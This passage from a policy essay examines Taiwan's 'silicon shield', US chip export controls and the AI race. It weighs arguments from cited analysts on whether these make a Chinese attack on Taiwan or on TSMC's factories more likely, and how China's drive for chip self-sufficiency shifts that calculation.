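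The table treats all chips as interchangeable. This assumption favours neither side much in the first year, but later the United States would have mostly ageing Nvidia chips, while China would add newer Ascends. The table also leaves out the damage a war would do to both economies, and Chinese factories might be bombed.

### The silicon shield

The writer Craig Addison proposed the "silicon shield" in 2000, according to the Korean-language article *반도체는 대만의 방패가 될 수 있을까* (2026) from ZDNet Korea. The idea is that China will not attack Taiwan because the world relies so heavily on the island's chips that an attack would paralyse the world economy, including China's. Some people add that the United States would have to defend Taiwan to protect its own chip supply.

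Taiwan's government encourages this second version by telling American foreign policy experts that the island is "indispensable" (Goldstein 2026, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*). In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that such ties could strengthen the shield.

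People disagree about how TSMC's American factories affect the United States' willingness to defend Taiwan. Goldstein fears that they will give the United States a larger economic stake in Taiwan and drag it into a war with a nuclear power. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home. Both effects are possible at different times. For now, American and Taiwanese companies are becoming more closely linked, and 13 of the nearly 20 plants that TSMC is developing are in Taiwan, so the United States will depend on Taiwan's chips well into the 2030s.

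Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, thinks people overrate Taiwan's "silicon shield". In the Chinese-language NOWnews report *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃* (2026), Young doubts that countries would send troops just to protect their chip supply. Taiwan matters to its partners regardless of chips, because it lies in the chain of islands between China and the open Pacific. Young adds that TSMC dislikes the term "shield" because a shield is usually the first thing to be hit.

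Relying on the shield can also make Taiwan less safe. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, by McCallion (2022), a fellow at Defense Priorities, cites an argument that belief in the shield probably helped to keep Taiwan's defence spending low.

### How the controls could invite an attack

Taiwan's chip factories deter a Chinese attack only if China would lose something valuable when they stop. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that American export controls have reversed this effect. The controls cut China off from TSMC's best chips, while the American lead in AI still depends on them. Stopping the factories would therefore hurt China less than before and the United States more.

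The danger of an attack would be greatest if China's leaders came to believe that the United States was close to an AI breakthrough that China could not match. Beijing might then see an attack as a way to win Taiwan and slow American AI at once. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see a reason for China to act sooner rather than later. They do not expect American factories to be able to do without Taiwan before 2030, and once they can, stopping Taiwan's output would achieve less. The PLA's 2027 deadline, the Communist Party congress late that year, and the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States all fall within the same few years.

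Powers-Riggs and Bresnick qualify this argument, saying that political considerations will matter most to Beijing, that China's economy is fragile, and that its leaders may think talk of human-level AI is exaggerated.

Events since their article appeared give the argument mixed support. Washington has tightened some controls, notably on renting chips abroad, and Taiwan plans to make unauthorised exports of advanced AI chips to China a crime, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. China's access to Taiwanese chips is therefore shrinking, which the argument depends on.

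But Beijing has also turned away chips made in Taiwan, notably the H200s held in Hong Kong. A government that feared falling hopelessly behind would probably have let them in. The decision suggests Beijing cares more about building its own industry than about catching up this year. American controls are therefore only part of the reason China would lose less if Taiwan's factories shut down.

### Would an attack stop an American breakthrough?

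The argument for striking the factories is weaker if powerful AI is only a year or two away, because American companies could build it with chips they already have. About 43,000 H100s could train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in 90 days, and that is less than 0.2 percent of the American stock assumed in the table.

If powerful AI were more than five years away, factories in Arizona, Intel and Samsung would have time to replace part of Taiwan's lost output. An attack would help China most if the breakthrough needed several more years of rapid growth in computing power. That is a real possibility, because experiments and AI systems that do research use far more chips than final training runs. But it is a narrow reason to start a war that could go nuclear.

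China's leaders may not reason this way. They could easily overestimate how close the United States is to overwhelming AI superiority, or how much a shutdown would slow it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that what leaders believe matters more than the facts. American companies may make this misjudgement more likely by predicting such superiority within a few years.

### Capturing the factories or destroying them

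McCallion reports that in 2022 a Chinese economist said China "must seize TSMC" if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. But China could not run the captured factories for long. TSMC's most advanced lines need American machines and design software, Japanese chemicals, and ASML's EUV machines, which contain German lasers and mirrors. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the EUV machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". McCallion calls the factories a "hollow prize", which seems right at least until China can build its own EUV machines.

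That reply doesn't work against someone who wants the factories to stop. The semiconductor analyst Claus Assholm has asked whether Beijing might plan to destroy Taiwan's chip industry instead of capturing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. Assholm's scenario also removes South Korea's capacity. Taiwan has 22 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, South Korea 28 percent and China 12 percent, and Assholm expects China's share to rise to about a third if the other two were gone.

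Assholm's own figures give a smaller jump. China would have 12 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 24 percent. If only Taiwan's factories stopped, China would have 12 of 78, or about 15 percent. The figures cover all kinds of chips, so they are weak evidence about AI chips. Assholm presents the idea as a scenario, and there is no public evidence that Beijing has such a plan.

Destroying the factories would also ruin the economy of the island Beijing says it wants to govern and make its people much harder to win over. But a blockade would stop the factories without bombing them, by cutting off fuel and materials, and Beijing could lift it later.

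A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal suggested threatening to destroy TSMC's plants so that China would gain nothing from an invasion, and Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, later backed the idea. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* replies that American companies could disable the plants just by withdrawing support, and that such talk helps Chinese propaganda and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. If Beijing wanted to deny the chips to the United States, the threat could even encourage an invasion, because destroying the plants would achieve that aim.

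### Beijing's aims are older than the chip industry

The two CFR articles also argue that chips matter little to Beijing's decision on whether to attack. The Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and would want it just as much if Taiwan were poor and agricultural. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the economic cost. On this view, Taiwan's chip industry would make a war more economically damaging but does not protect the island.

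This is a strong reply to the claim that chip controls could cause a war by themselves, but a weaker one to the claim that they could affect its timing. China's government has wanted control of Taiwan for more than 75 years without going to war for it, and has been waiting for the right conditions. One of those conditions is how much it would lose in a war. If the controls reduce those losses or lead it to expect its position to get worse, they could bring a war forward.

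China's own AI industry gives Beijing another reason to wait. A war would cut the industry off from rented data centres, smuggled chips and American models to copy, which have helped Chinese developers stay only six or seven months behind. China's chip output is also due to grow quickly after 2028. If Beijing believes its own forecasts, it expects its position to improve and has little reason to risk its chip factories now.

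### Does home-made supply remove a restraint?

Pham and Scholten think that the chip limits slowly make an attack more likely. They argue that trade prevents war when it involves things a country cannot replace, whatever its total value. Trade with Europe did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because Russia could sell its oil elsewhere, but China cannot replace ASML's chipmaking machines. They call the network of suppliers that China cannot replace a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

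Each Chinese substitute weakens the network. Pham and Scholten blame American policy for part of this, because controls force China to develop replacements in peacetime that it would otherwise have needed only after starting a war. They want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that their advice depends on how the risk of war changes over time. Someone who thinks war is likely in the next few years, and much less likely later, might reasonably prefer to keep China short of chips now.

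China's drive for self-sufficiency, however, began before the controls. Beijing set the 70 percent target in 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls. The controls have probably sped up the effort by giving Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to accept worse chips, but lifting the controls would not end it. Beijing's refusal of the H200s makes that fairly clear.

Home-made production has so far removed only a small part of what restrains China from attacking Taiwan. China can make enough AI chips for most battlefield uses, so losing TSMC would not disarm the PLA. But its factories still need foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and a war would put those supplies at risk. The restraint has therefore shifted from China's need for finished chips to its need for these supplies.

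If Washington banned the servicing of foreign machines in Chinese factories, it could cut Chinese chip output quickly, but it could then no longer threaten that ban to deter an attack. Keeping some of the supply open gives China something to lose, but lets it make more chips in the meantime.

The restraint will weaken further if China learns to make its own DUV machines in quantity and then its own EUV machines, perhaps in the early 2030s. By then, new factories in Arizona should also have reduced what China could gain by stopping Taiwan's factories. Nobody can say which change will come faster. If Chinese toolmakers succeed while American chips are still mostly packaged in Taiwan, a shutdown would hurt China less but still do great harm to the United States.
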